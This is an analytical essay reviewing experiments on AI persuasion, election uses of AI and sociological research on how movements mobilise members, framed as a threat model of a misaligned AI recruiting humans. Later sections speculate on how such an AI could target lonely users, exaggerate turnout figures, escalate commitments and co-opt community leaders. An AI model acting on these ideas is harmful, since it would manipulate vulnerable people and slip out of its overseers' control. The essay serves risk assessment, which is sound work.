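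The other trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada whose child was unvaccinated or who weren't sure. On average, they put their chance of having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100. Some parents talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes, others read official health information for at least as long, and a control group received nothing. GPT-4o was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructions to encourage vaccination, in either its normal style or a chattier one.

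The chatbots immediately raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, by *d* = 0.48 in the normal style and 0.33 in the chatty one, while the official information raised them by 0.53. After 45 days, only the effect of the official information was still detectable. None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated, donations to a vaccination charity, or clicks on a link to book a pharmacy appointment.

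We can't be sure from these trials that chatbots can move willing parents to act but have little effect on reluctant ones, because the trials also differed in many other ways. In China, organisers sent parents the link every four days, and those reminders may have prompted some bookings by themselves. As the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* points out, the Chinese trial also didn't compare the chatbot with other persuasive material, so a good leaflet might have done as well.

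The second trial's null result is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the 5.3 percentage points found in China. Of the 893 parents who answered the question after 45 days, 82 (about 9%) said their child had been vaccinated. With a little over 200 parents in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5 points.

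Sehgal and colleagues also describe a trial on bowel cancer screening. A chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but didn't even change their intentions about having a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange.

### How far up the ladder the evidence goes

These outcomes fall at different points on the scale from stated opinions to coordinated action, and some are hard to place. Signing an anonymous petition, for instance, is hardly more than stating an opinion. Having a child vaccinated takes a parent's time and money, but it also protects the child.

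| Rung | What people could do | Effect of talking to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Rate a petition, policy, fund or conspiracy theory | Clear changes in most tests |
| Intention | Say they would share a post, see an adviser or vaccinate a child | Mixed, and intentions to vaccinate faded within 45 days |
| Token act | Sign a petition, give part of a bonus or click up to 100 times | Large increases in signing, smaller or uncertain ones elsewhere |
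| Token act, months later | Give part of a new bonus | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Costly act | Book or get a vaccination | An increase in China, none detectable in the other trial |
| Sustained action | Not tested | Unknown |
| Coordinated action | Not tested | Unknown |

The evidence covers only single acts. Vaccination is the most demanding of them, but parents do it for their own family on the advice of health authorities, so even the positive trial is weak evidence of whether people would go to similar trouble for someone else's purposes. A fairer test would be to ask people to give up a Saturday for a cause they had no stake in, and then to ask them again the following week.

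No one in these experiments was asked to keep doing anything, or to do something that would work only if others did their part. Unlike a library rota, a petition doesn't depend on other people in this way, because each signature counts whether or not anyone else signs.

Everyone who signed in the British experiments agreed to receive emails from the organisation. The organisation could therefore have counted how many later donated, came to a meeting or unsubscribed. Hackenburg and colleagues passed the names on without storing them and report no such follow-up, so nobody knows whether any of the extra signers did anything else for the cause.

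## What happens when nobody is paid to listen

Outside an experiment, a persuader has to find an audience first, so total influence depends on two factors:

total influence = number of people who engage × average effect on each of them

Experimenters pay for exposure to a message so that they can measure its persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure usually matters more because it varies much more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one.

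This makes AI's lead over professionals look less secure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as canvassers did. But a campaign that replaced its canvassers with AI would lose influence if only half as many people were willing to talk to the AI.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when nobody has to discuss politics. He randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a chatbot he had built to argue covertly against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

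Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

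The gap is too large to be chance. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the covert effect is roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way. So the true covert effect could be zero, but it is unlikely to be more than about a third of the overt one.

It is less clear why the covert effect was so small. The chatbot may have persuaded people weakly, or the policy may rarely have come up. The average effect on the group is the share of users who discussed the policy multiplied by the average effect on those who did. The result would therefore be the same if about 9% of users had a covert discussion that worked as well as an overt one, or if every user had one that worked about 9% as well. Many combinations in between would also fit, such as 30% of users having discussions that worked about 30% as well.

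Fading complicates this further, because the overt conversation came at the end, whereas a covert argument in the second week had six weeks to wear off. If the covert discussions took place a month before the final survey on average, and their effects faded to about 39% of their original size, as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, the share of users who discussed the policy could have been about 24%.

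Rare exposure is a plausible explanation, because someone can use an assistant for months without mentioning a particular economic policy. But hiding the aim may also have weakened the persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes shopping experiments in which a model promoted certain products. About 61% of participants chose one of them when the model could persuade freely, compared with 41% when it was told to hide its persuasive intent. However, the models in the petition experiments also hid their aim and still got many people to sign. They had a whole conversation about the petition, while a chatbot answering a passing question about the economy may have room for only a sentence or two of persuasion.

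If the problem was too little exposure, a recruiting AI could raise the subject itself, at the risk of driving users away, or choose a subject they already bring up every day. These changes would help less if covert persuasion is weak even when the subject comes up. Kalla's chatbot also argued against people's existing views, so his result is weak evidence about an AI that looks for people who already agree and tries to get them to act.

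### The price of an audience

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of finding an audience and persuading it. Their first experiment compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained a month later.

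The researchers then used advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The last column of the table shows the cost of one extra supporter, which is the cost of each contact divided by its expected lasting effect.

| How the persuader reaches people | Cost per contact | Expected lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
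|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

Only the $74 estimate is for people who listened without being paid. The two cheaper ways to get a conversation involve paying people to take part, as experimenters do.

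The comparison with advertising also depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that, outside the experiment, a chatbot would keep its full effect but a video would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Using the median answer, 14%, would cut the cost of persuading a voter by video to about $7, and AI would then cost seven to ten times as much as advertising. The researchers had reason to choose a low figure for video, since field experiments often find that campaigns barely change votes, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all.

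Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models released in 2025 raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $30 and $50.

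However, a better model doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation. The advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 extra supporters. Chen and colleagues warn that these figures may be too high, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

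### Telling people what the chatbot wants

A persuader that is open about its purpose may lose some of its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that worked for a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but what people learned about it varied:

| What participants learned | Change in attitude |
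|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| The chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| It was an AI, and its instructions told it to argue for the policy and hide that aim | 6.3 points |

The AI label gave people little new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to tell users when they are talking to an AI. On this evidence, the rule will do little to limit persuasion.

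People who had read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. But they didn't leave sooner, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label. Because those rounds were compulsory, the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have refused to start.

Other tests of disclosure give mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gives some protection. The warning that Costello and colleagues gave conspiracy believers made no detectable difference, but their experiment was too small to rule out a halving like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. In the shopping experiments, the share of participants who chose a promoted product fell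 from 61% to 55.5% when they saw a "Sponsored" label and knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, but that drop could be chance.

Seeing that an AI was told to conceal its aim may put people on guard in a way that a general warning doesn't, but half the effect still remained. Disclosure also works only if someone knows what the AI is trying to do and reports it truthfully. The developers of a misaligned AI could publish its full instructions and still omit the goal that matters, because they didn't give the AI that goal.

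People also dislike the idea of AI outreach before they have experienced it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. In both countries, people found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a person and more threatening to their autonomy. They also expected it to do less good, trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

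The researchers also measured willingness to take part, but did not find the same consistent drop for AI. People may disapprove of a chatbot and still answer it. Judging a description is easier than ignoring a message, so these ratings can't predict how many people would reply to a real message.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of campaigns in the US elections of November 2026 used AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

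Vector Political, a firm that runs such conversations, reports over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations. The firm sells the service and decides what counts as a conversation. Its figures show how many people talked to its AI, but without a control group they can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

In July, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, gave more detail in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). He said that 5 to 10% of people reply, 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, and some talk to the AI for hours. In most campaigns of this kind, a person writes the first text and the AI takes over when someone answers.

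The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put spending by campaigns and their allies on AI-generated advertisements at over $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, won even though one of the advertisements showed him hiding in a Trojan horse with a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".

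The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle thinks many of these advertisements failed because they were absurd, and that true stories from real people work better. A programmer in Dallas told NHPR that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall what any of the advertisements had shown. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser expects that voters won't be able to tell real from fake by 2028.

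These are impressions, and the election result is weak evidence for them. Many polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements could have gained the Republicans a point when they needed five.

Foreign governments had trouble reaching voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* cites the research firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts to publish over 150,000 posts and over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that an operation must first reach people, and that most small ones probably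 never do.

All this fits Simon's view that attention is hard to win and Tadepalli's that AI persuasion has had little visible effect. But most of it, as with Tadepalli's examples, was one-way messaging rather than conversation. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian also told CNA that some attempts may not have come to light yet, partly because the people targeted have a reason to keep quiet. Someone who went on to help an operation would have a stronger reason.

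### From three million texts to a petition

Vector Political's count allows a rough estimate of what the petition experiments would mean for an ordinary campaign. Its 3 million texts led to 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. If that effect carried over in full, 35,000 conversations would produce about 6,900 extra signatures, or 2.3 for every 1,000 texts sent.

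| Effect of a conversation on signing | Extra signatures | Per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7 pp, as in the second experiment | 6,900 | 2.3 |
| 12.8 pp, as in the first experiment | 4,500 | 1.5 |
| 9.9 pp, if disclosure halved the larger effect | 3,400 | 1.1 |

The estimate assumes that each conversation was with a different person, lasted long enough to have the full effect and ended with a petition form. It also assumes that people who answer a campaign's text respond to persuasion as paid participants do. Those who answer the text could be easier to mobilise if most of them already support the candidate, or harder if many of them reply to complain.

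The firm may also have sent some people more than one text. If it sent each person three, about 3.5% of the people it contacted had a conversation, and the extra signatures would still total 6,900, or 0.69% of the number of people contacted.

If all three million texts had led to conversations, the same effect would have produced about 590,000 signatures, about 86 times the total from the conversations that took place. Persuasive skill makes much less difference than engagement. The best strategy in the second petition experiment would yield about 8,300 signatures from those conversations, and the worst about 5,700. Even an AI that got an extra signature from every conversation would only multiply the total by five.

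### People who already talk to a chatbot

A company that runs a popular assistant can reach people without texting strangers, because users start the conversations themselves, and some of them ask about politics. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025.

Current assistants mostly avoid naming a candidate when people ask how to vote. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a project in which Princeton researchers recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through their accounts. Before the election, when the questions asked which candidate best matched a voter's priorities, ChatGPT named a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, when the questions asked who the user should have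 voted for, it named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, 78% of its answers to such questions cited an official source of voting information, and afterwards none did. This suggests that OpenAI had set the model to be cautious during the campaign, but a misaligned AI with the same users might not be cautious.

Users rarely challenge the answers they get, either. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic news report, describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations that about 74,000 Americans had with ChatGPT over a year. In conversations about politics, law and government, users disputed an answer 1.6% of the time and asked for supporting evidence 0.22% of the time. Many of these conversations may have been about routine matters, such as filling in a form, where there was little to dispute.

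In the same study, health accounted for 22% of the conversations that the researchers could classify, and a fifth of those, or about one in 23 of all classified conversations, were about emotional support. If users of Kalla's chatbot seldom mentioned economic policy, a recruiter looking for lonely or unhappy people would have many more openings than that chatbot had. Kalla's result shows that regular use of a chatbot doesn't by itself expose people to much persuasion on a chosen policy, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the AI began with its users' own troubles.

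A recruiter also needs far fewer people than a campaign does, and a small average effect can include a few people who moved a lot. Kalla's average of 0.034 standard deviations could result from fewer than 2% of users moving by two standard deviations and the rest not moving at all.

If one in 10,000 people who talked to an AI became a recruit (an invented rate), each recruit would cost between $24,000 and $37,000 at the prices Chen and colleagues paid per conversation. For about $31,000, a recruiter could instead hire someone full-time for a year at $15 an hour. An AI that people already use as their assistant would not have to pay them to talk to it.

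Text campaigns produce a few such people too. By Santalucia's figures, 5,000 to 20,000 of every million people a campaign contacts will exchange ten or more texts with its AI. Someone who talks for hours has only one vote, so the campaign gains little from the extra conversation. A recruiter would want to know whether she kept talking because she was lonely, enjoyed arguing or cared about the cause, and whether she would turn up in person if the AI asked.

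## How movements turn sympathisers into committed members

Movements have long struggled to get sympathisers to turn up, and sociologists have measured how many stay at home. In October 1983 about 550,000 people marched in The Hague against a plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. For *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed Dutch residents to find out who had gone and at what stage the others had dropped out.

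### Four steps to a peace march

To take part, a person had to sympathise with the cause, hear about the march, want to go, and then actually go.

| Step | Share of everyone surveyed | Lost since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | 74% | 26% |
| Heard about the march | About 60% | About 20% |
| Wanted to go | About 10% | About 83% |
| Went | 4% | About 60% |

The sample was small, so the 4% represents only a handful of marchers, but national turnout was also just under 4% of the population.

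The movement lost most people between hearing about the march and wanting to go. Turnout would have risen from 4% to only 5.4% if the organisers had won over every opponent and the converts had then behaved like other sympathisers. Telling every sympathiser about the march would have raised it to about 5%. Turnout would have reached 8% if twice as many of the people who had heard about the march had wanted to go. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people come to agree with something, and in this case even complete agreement would have added less than one and a half points to turnout.

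Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Open Closed Mobilization patterns*, note that nobody took part in the march unless the organisers had reached them. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, sympathisers who heard about the march also had to think that marching would have some effect, know other people who were going, and be free of obstacles such as illness or work. Friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence than peace organisations on who intended to go.

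Even a signature can be hard to get if people have time to reconsider. Oegema and Klandermans later studied a petition against the same missiles. Of the people who said they would sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest didn't sign. About 70% of the original group therefore signed, assuming nobody who had changed their mind did. Both kinds of dropout were weakly committed to the campaign. Those who changed their minds also lacked support from the people around them, and those who failed to sign had little contact with signers. In the British experiments with AI, by contrast, the petition form appeared as soon as the chat ended.

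Living close to the problem doesn't guarantee action either. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, local residents founded a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part. *Micromobilization* lists the main reasons that the other 87% gave:

| Reason for not taking part | Share of non-participants |
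|---|---|
| Didn't know the group existed | 26% |
| Family and personal preoccupations | 18% |
| Opposed to joining any group | 9% |
| Nobody had invited them | 8% |
| Economic pressures | 7% |
| Disagreed with the group's tactics | 6% |
| Thought others could do the work | 5% |

An AI could easily deal with two of these reasons by telling people about the group and inviting them. Those two reasons account for about a third of the non-participants, though some of those people would surely have found another reason to stay away. An AI could do much less about a sick child or a second job.

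Economists would have expected more people to say that others could do the work. If the plant stays closed, everyone nearby benefits, so each resident has a reason to leave the effort to her neighbours. This is the free-rider problem, though few people would readily admit to free-riding in a survey. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, observes that long-term activists know they are giving others a free ride. They do the work because they care a lot and believe that nobody else will do it. A recruiter needs people like this, but a general rise in sympathy may not produce any.

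### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations ran a project called Freedom Summer, which brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. Three civil rights workers were murdered as the project was starting. Some of the applicants the organisers had accepted never went.

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 volunteers who took part in a dangerous project with those of 241 who withdrew. All of them had volunteered, so general sympathy could hardly explain who went. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants.

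McAdam concluded that strong beliefs make people willing to take part in dangerous or demanding activism, while a history of activism and a supportive network lead them to follow through. In this account, belief was necessary, but it predicted who would take part less well than personal connections did.

Practical circumstances also limited who could volunteer. *Micromobilization* reports McAdam's later finding that only 22% of the Freedom Summer volunteers had full-time jobs, and 70% of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married and 2% had children. About 90% had already been active in some political, religious or civic organisation, so the organisers had little need to turn indifferent people into activists in one step.

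The comparison is unusually informative because everyone in it had applied, but the applicants' friends were not randomly assigned. Someone already determined to go might have befriended other volunteers for that reason. Some students also needed their parents' permission, and parents who refused may already have kept their children away from activist groups. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013), in *The social psychology of protest*, acknowledge that most evidence in the field is correlational and has this weakness.

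### What friends do that leaflets can't

Still, the finding about ties is probably the most firmly established one about collective behaviour, according to David Snow and Pamela Oliver. Their chapter in *Sociological Perspectives on Social Psychology* (Cook, Fine and House, 1995) cites evidence from religious cults, the women's movement, riots and even victory celebrations. In *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (2014), Walgrave and Wouters used data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations to study who asks others to come. The most active recruiters were committed to the cause and knew people who were open to taking part.

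Friends seem to matter less for passing on news than for rewarding people who come and disapproving of people who don't. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans add that people in a network hold each other to their promises. For example, someone who has told three friends she will be on the coach at seven has to explain herself to all three if she doesn't turn up.

People can also form ties with a movement's members before they share its beliefs. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women who had joined a movement. Friends, partners or relatives had recruited 26 of them, and the other eight had become involved on their own initiative. Many of the women said they had joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change had come after they met people in the movement. The persuasion experiments might suggest the opposite order, in which an argument changes someone's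 mind and she then looks for a way to help.

The more strongly people identify with a group, the more they feel an inner obligation to behave as good members of it, so a teacher who sees herself as a union member is more likely to join a strike. Taking part also seems to strengthen that identity. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans describe research in which pride after a success and anger after a failure both motivated people to act again. This may help explain why activists continue when they don't expect to win.

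Personal ties don't always explain who joins a movement. Snow and Oliver point out that isolated people sometimes play an important part, and that ties couldn't predict which Berkeley students joined Freedom Summer, because almost everyone there knew activists. *Micromobilization* cites research finding that many American opponents of abortion sought out the movement by themselves, while most supporters of abortion rights joined because somebody recruited them. So a strong enough belief can sometimes lead people to join without a friend recruiting them, and an AI recruiter that talked to millions of people might find many who already held such beliefs.

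### Joining a new religion and staying in it

In the 1970s, the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, had a reputation for brainwashing young people at residential workshops. Guests spent a weekend or longer among attentive members and heard long lectures on the church's theology. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker reported her research on what happened to about 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979.

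| Outcome | Share of workshop guests |
|---|---|
| Had no further involvement | About 90% |
| Joined for more than a week | About 8% |
| Were still members two years later | Less than 4% |

These guests had already agreed to spend at least a night with the church. Barker estimated that at least 999 in 1,000 of all the people who visited one of its centres that year had resisted recruitment by the mid-1980s.

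Recruiters at the workshops met guests in person, had their attention for days and surrounded them with believers. A chatbot in a ten-minute experiment has none of these advantages. Barker took the low success rate as evidence against brainwashing, because a technique that overrode people's will should have worked on more than a small minority.

Nearly half of those who joined for more than a week were still members after two years. Full-time members usually lived and worked together, so leaving meant giving up a home and most of their friends. This could keep a member in the group through weeks when her enthusiasm was low. No AI experiment has tested this kind of retention.

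### A million members and very few donors

Online campaigns attract supporters much more easily than the church did. In *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich examined the records of a Facebook group set up to oppose mass killing in Darfur, in western Sudan. The group had about 1.2 million members. More than 99.7% of them never donated through it, and about 72% never recruited anyone else. It raised roughly $90,000, or less than eight cents per member.

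About 28% of members recruited someone else, a respectable share. But inviting a friend on Facebook takes a few clicks, and a small minority of members did most of the recruiting. Members may also have donated directly to charities working in Darfur, and those donations wouldn't be in the group's records.

Offline, too, people are more willing to sign a petition than to join a demonstration. In European surveys between 2002 and 2010 that Klandermans cites, about 25% of people said they had signed a petition in the past year, and 6 to 7% had been on a lawful demonstration. These rates cover all causes, so the share who would demonstrate for a recruiter's particular cause would be much lower.

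Movements can use token acts to start involving people. *Micromobilization* observes that people tend to commit themselves in stages, going to meetings before they risk arrest. But the first stage doesn't reliably lead to the next. In McAdam's research with Ronnelle Paulsen, past membership of an activist organisation predicted later activism only for people who had developed a strong activist identity and had ties that reinforced it. A Facebook group with a million members who never meet may not give most of them that identity or those ties.

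### Radical opinions and radical acts

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) distinguish two kinds of change and describe each as a pyramid. They argue that governments confuse the two when they worry, as they often have, that people with extreme views will move step by step towards violence.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
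| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Attacks civilians |
| Upper middle | Thinks violence is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Lower middle | Sympathises with the cause | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing for it |

A person can be high on one pyramid and at the base of the other. The great majority of people who think political violence is justified never commit any. Some people with no history of extreme views join violent groups because a friend or lover belongs, or because they want excitement, status or revenge for a personal wrong. People can also skip levels within a pyramid.

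The same distinction applies to recruits for a peaceful cause. A persuasion experiment that moved someone from sympathy to a sense of duty would be a great success, but that person might still do nothing. Someone with weak opinions might become a reliable helper because she likes the other helpers. Opinion surveys alone would therefore be a poor way to detect that an AI had started to recruit people, and could also raise false alarms.

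Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans point out that people who are willing to demonstrate are not necessarily willing to use violence. People who feel they can achieve something tend to prefer petitions and marches, they write, while illegal protest is more likely to attract people who feel powerless. A recruiter who wanted someone to break the law might have to convince her that legal methods were hopeless, whereas most movements try to convince people that their efforts will work.

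### One missing volunteer

Whether someone acts also depends on what she expects others to do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join in before she does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot alone, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter. The two crowds have almost the same attitudes, although a newspaper would describe only the first as a mob.

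The model shows how fragile the library's rota can be. Suppose ten residents would each give up their Saturdays if enough others had already signed up, and the number of others they need ranges from 0 to 9.

| Who is available | How sign-ups proceed | Final number |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Each new name is enough to bring in the next person | 10 |
| All except the resident with a threshold of 1 | One person signs up, and everyone else is waiting for at least two | 1 |

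If one volunteer stays away, the library loses the other nine too. A survey of those nine would not reveal the problem, because each is as willing to volunteer as before. Klandermans describes the same mechanism in protest movements, where the expectation that few people will come can be self-fulfilling.

An organiser might get round the problem by lying. Suppose she tells each of the nine privately that nine others have signed up. All nine come on the first Saturday, and each counts eight others. The resident who needed nine doesn't come back. The next week each volunteer sees only seven others, so the resident who needed eight stops coming too, and by the ninth Saturday only one volunteer is left.

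But the lie could also come true. If the resident with a threshold of 1 had stayed available but become slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2, the sign-ups would still stop at one. If the organiser then told everyone that nine others were coming, all ten would turn up, and none would have a reason to leave because each would see nine others there. False reassurance can start cooperation that the actual turnout then sustains, provided that enough people are willing to take part.

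Real people don't have fixed thresholds for joining, and they care who else is taking part as well as how many. A resident might come if one close friend does, but stay at home even if 20 strangers are going. Whether someone joins therefore depends on both ties and thresholds, and a recruiter who knew both could approach people in the best order.

### What a conversational AI could supply

The research on movements predates conversational AI, so we can only infer whether an AI could turn sympathisers into committed members in the same ways. AI seems best suited to securing repeated small commitments. It could ask for something slightly larger each week, keep track of what a person had promised and remind her the evening before, much as models in the petition experiments led people from shared values to a pledge. Human organisers do this too, but they have limited time. It would be harder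 for an AI to make the early steps public, and people can easily break a promise if no other person knows about it.

An AI could probably supply personal ties in part. Some users become attached to chatbots, and an AI could show approval or disappointment as a friend would. But the ties that mattered in Freedom Summer were to other participants, who would also be in Mississippi. An AI could create such ties by introducing its recruits to one another, which would also let them compare what it had told them.

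An AI recruiter might do best with people who have few friends. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* argues that New Age and similar movements, unlike most others, recruit people who lack close and emotionally satisfying networks. These movements then lack the grassroots support that has helped other movements act collectively. An AI that recruited lonely people could likewise end up with followers who were devoted to it but hard to organise.

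An AI could plausibly appeal to group identity where the group already exists. It could remind a nurse what nurses owe one another, and adapt its appeal to whichever identity the user mentioned most. Creating a new identity would be harder, because people would have to take part in group activities together, even if an AI wrote the songs. Klandermans describes how movements use marches, songs, rituals and meetings to let members celebrate belonging, and how militants sometimes call their organisation a second family.

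An AI could make others' participation visible by telling people how many had joined, and it could exaggerate the number. It would also be well placed to coordinate recruits. Snow and Oliver describe a computer simulation in which one organiser could mobilise people more easily in a centralised network, because the person at the centre could reach the largest contributors with little effort. An AI that talks to everyone is already at the centre, without having to build the network first. Recruits who worked online might never learn how many others there were, but those who worked in person would find out at their first meeting.

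Shared risk is what an AI could least plausibly offer a recruit. Freedom Summer radicalised many volunteers, who faced the same dangers together. An AI can't go to jail with a recruit. It could tell her that its developers might shut it down for helping her, but she would have to take that on trust, and her own risk would be of a different kind. It could also send several recruits into danger together. They would then share the risk with one another and might form their strongest loyalties within the group. Those loyalties could serve the AI's purpose, or give the group the confidence to defy the AI.

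### Small shares, large movements

The same figures also support a less reassuring reading, that a movement can fail to mobilise most of the public and still draw a large crowd. The Dutch peace movement's demonstration in The Hague filled the city even though 96% of the public didn't take part. It was part of a wave of protest in which millions of people demonstrated across Western Europe in a single week, according to EBSCO's *Europeans Demonstrate Against Nuclear Weapons*. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2023) argue in *Dynamics of Demand* that low participation isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, because a viable movement needs a large reservoir of sympathisers to draw on. Klandermans adds that organisers usually recruit activists from people they know, and often need no others, because each additional activist soon adds less than the one before.

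A few hundred committed people can have a large effect. Fewer than a thousand applicants in McAdam's data went to Mississippi. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his later book on the project, they laid the groundwork for a national network of activists from which other major movements of the 1960s grew. The Unification Church failed to recruit almost everyone it approached and still became an international organisation. Neither had any means of persuasion beyond people talking, living and working together. If an AI could match a competent human organiser, a success rate of a few in a thousand would not by itself prevent it from recruiting people.

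Human organisers often had the advantage of starting with communities that somebody else had built. National civil rights organisations struggled to organise mass protests in the early 1950s because they lacked a mass base among Black Americans. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 succeeded because local ministers led it and brought in their congregations. Church finance committees collected money for the movement, and church meetings became planning meetings. Sociologists call this bloc recruitment because a whole group joins at once, with its friendships, habits and leaders already in place.

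An AI could try the same approach by persuading a minister or a union official instead of hundreds of individuals. It would then have to do very little of the slow work of turning strangers into committed members. But Klandermans warns that an organisation brought into a campaign may use it for its own ends, or its leaders may withdraw. The congregation in Montgomery followed ministers it had known for years, for a cause of its own. An AI that had persuaded only the minister would depend on him to keep the others involved, and on the others not asking where the idea came from.

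## What people do after weeks or months with an AI

In a romance-baiting scam, a worker for a criminal gang befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these gangs, many of them lured in by traffickers and forced to work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff had the job of finding targets and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI running a whole scam, partly because forced labour was still cheaper.

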